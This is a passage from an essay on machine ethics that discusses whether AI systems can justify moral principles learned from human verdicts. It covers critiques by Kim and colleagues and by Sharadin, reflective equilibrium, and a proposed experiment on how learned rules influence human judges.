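Even a theory that predicted every human verdict could be morally wrong. *Taking Principles Seriously* (Kim, Hooker and Donaldson, 2021) argues that facts about what people value cannot by themselves justify a principle about what anyone ought to do. For example, many people consider deception unethical, but that doesn't prove it is. One could add the premise that machines ought to share our values, but that premise needs a justification too.

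Training on ethicists' verdicts, as GenEth does, doesn't remove the problem. Kim and colleagues cite studies in which irrelevant factors influenced professional ethicists' judgments as much as other people's. They conclude that we need independently justified principles to decide which training data to trust. They mainly criticize neural networks, but the objection applies equally to readable rules learned from the same verdicts.

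Sharadin (2024) similarly argues in *Morality first?* that developers can use training on human ratings to teach an AI system to make whatever moral judgments they want. He compares the result to a machine that can be taught to give any answer about an object's mass, rather than one that weighs it.

The objection has less force in law because a legal precedent, unlike a moral verdict, can create an obligation even if the decision was unwise.

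Kim and colleagues propose that people supply the ethical principles and that machines learn only the facts needed to apply them. One of their principles requires that your reasons for an action still make sense if everyone with the same reasons acts the same way. Suppose an ambulance driver wants to use the siren and lights whenever this would shorten a trip. If every ambulance did so, even without an emergency, other drivers might start ignoring sirens, and using them would no longer save time. Data on drivers' behavior can show whether this would happen, but it matters ethically because of the principle.

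Awad and colleagues asked people a similar question about cutting in line and used the answers to predict their verdicts, whereas Kim and colleagues would use such answers to test whether the verdicts are justified.

Their proposal still depends on its principles being right, and they don't try to defend those principles in detail. If the principle had allowed sirens on every trip, many people would have doubted it. This suggests that judgments about cases play some role in justifying principles after all. Knight, in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, agrees that nobody can derive moral principles from morally neutral facts, but concludes that we therefore have to appeal to human judgment in some way.

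### Using a learned theory to revise the verdicts

The method Knight defends, reflective equilibrium, comes from the philosopher John Rawls. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains, people start with judgments they made when they were well informed, calm and had nothing to gain. They look for principles that explain these judgments, then revise the principles, the judgments or both until the two agree.

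In a narrow equilibrium, the principles fit the initial judgments with only minor corrections. Similarly, ILASP can learn rules that don't fit a few verdicts, with a penalty for each. In a wide equilibrium, people also consider rival principles, arguments and background theories, and they may change any of their judgments. A learner can propose principles, but people have to decide whether those principles justify changing a verdict.

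For example, suppose judges often excused people who broke promises to strangers, and the learner returned an exception for strangers. After reading it, the judges might decide the exception is right, or realize they had been unfair to strangers and correct their verdicts. They might also notice that the strangers in these cases had not relied on the promises. They could then add a predicate for reliance and run the learner again.

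Readable rules make such a pattern visible, but the judges might also accept a bad rule because it looks authoritative. If they then change their verdicts to match it, the theory will fit the data better but be no better justified.

To avoid principles that fit our judgments only by accident, the philosopher Norman Daniels proposed looking for support that doesn't come from those same judgments. An exception for rain might match every verdict in a small casebase, but nothing else we believe about promises explains why rain alone should excuse breaking one. The judges should also keep their original verdicts and record why they changed any of them, so that others can check the revisions.

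Critics object that a coherent set of beliefs can still be false, and that people who start from different judgments may reach different equilibria. In one study, the order and wording of cases biased professional philosophers' judgments, and neither reflection nor expertise reduced these effects. Defenders answer that people can take such findings into account when they revise their views.

Researchers could test how much a learned theory influences this process. They could take two theories that fit the verdicts equally well, show one to half of the judges and the other to the rest, then ask everyone to revise their verdicts and explain the changes. If each group simply moved toward the theory it saw, that would support Kim and colleagues' demand for independent principles. If both groups found the same faults and reached similar verdicts, that would strengthen the case for reflective equilibrium,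 although the groups could still share a bias.
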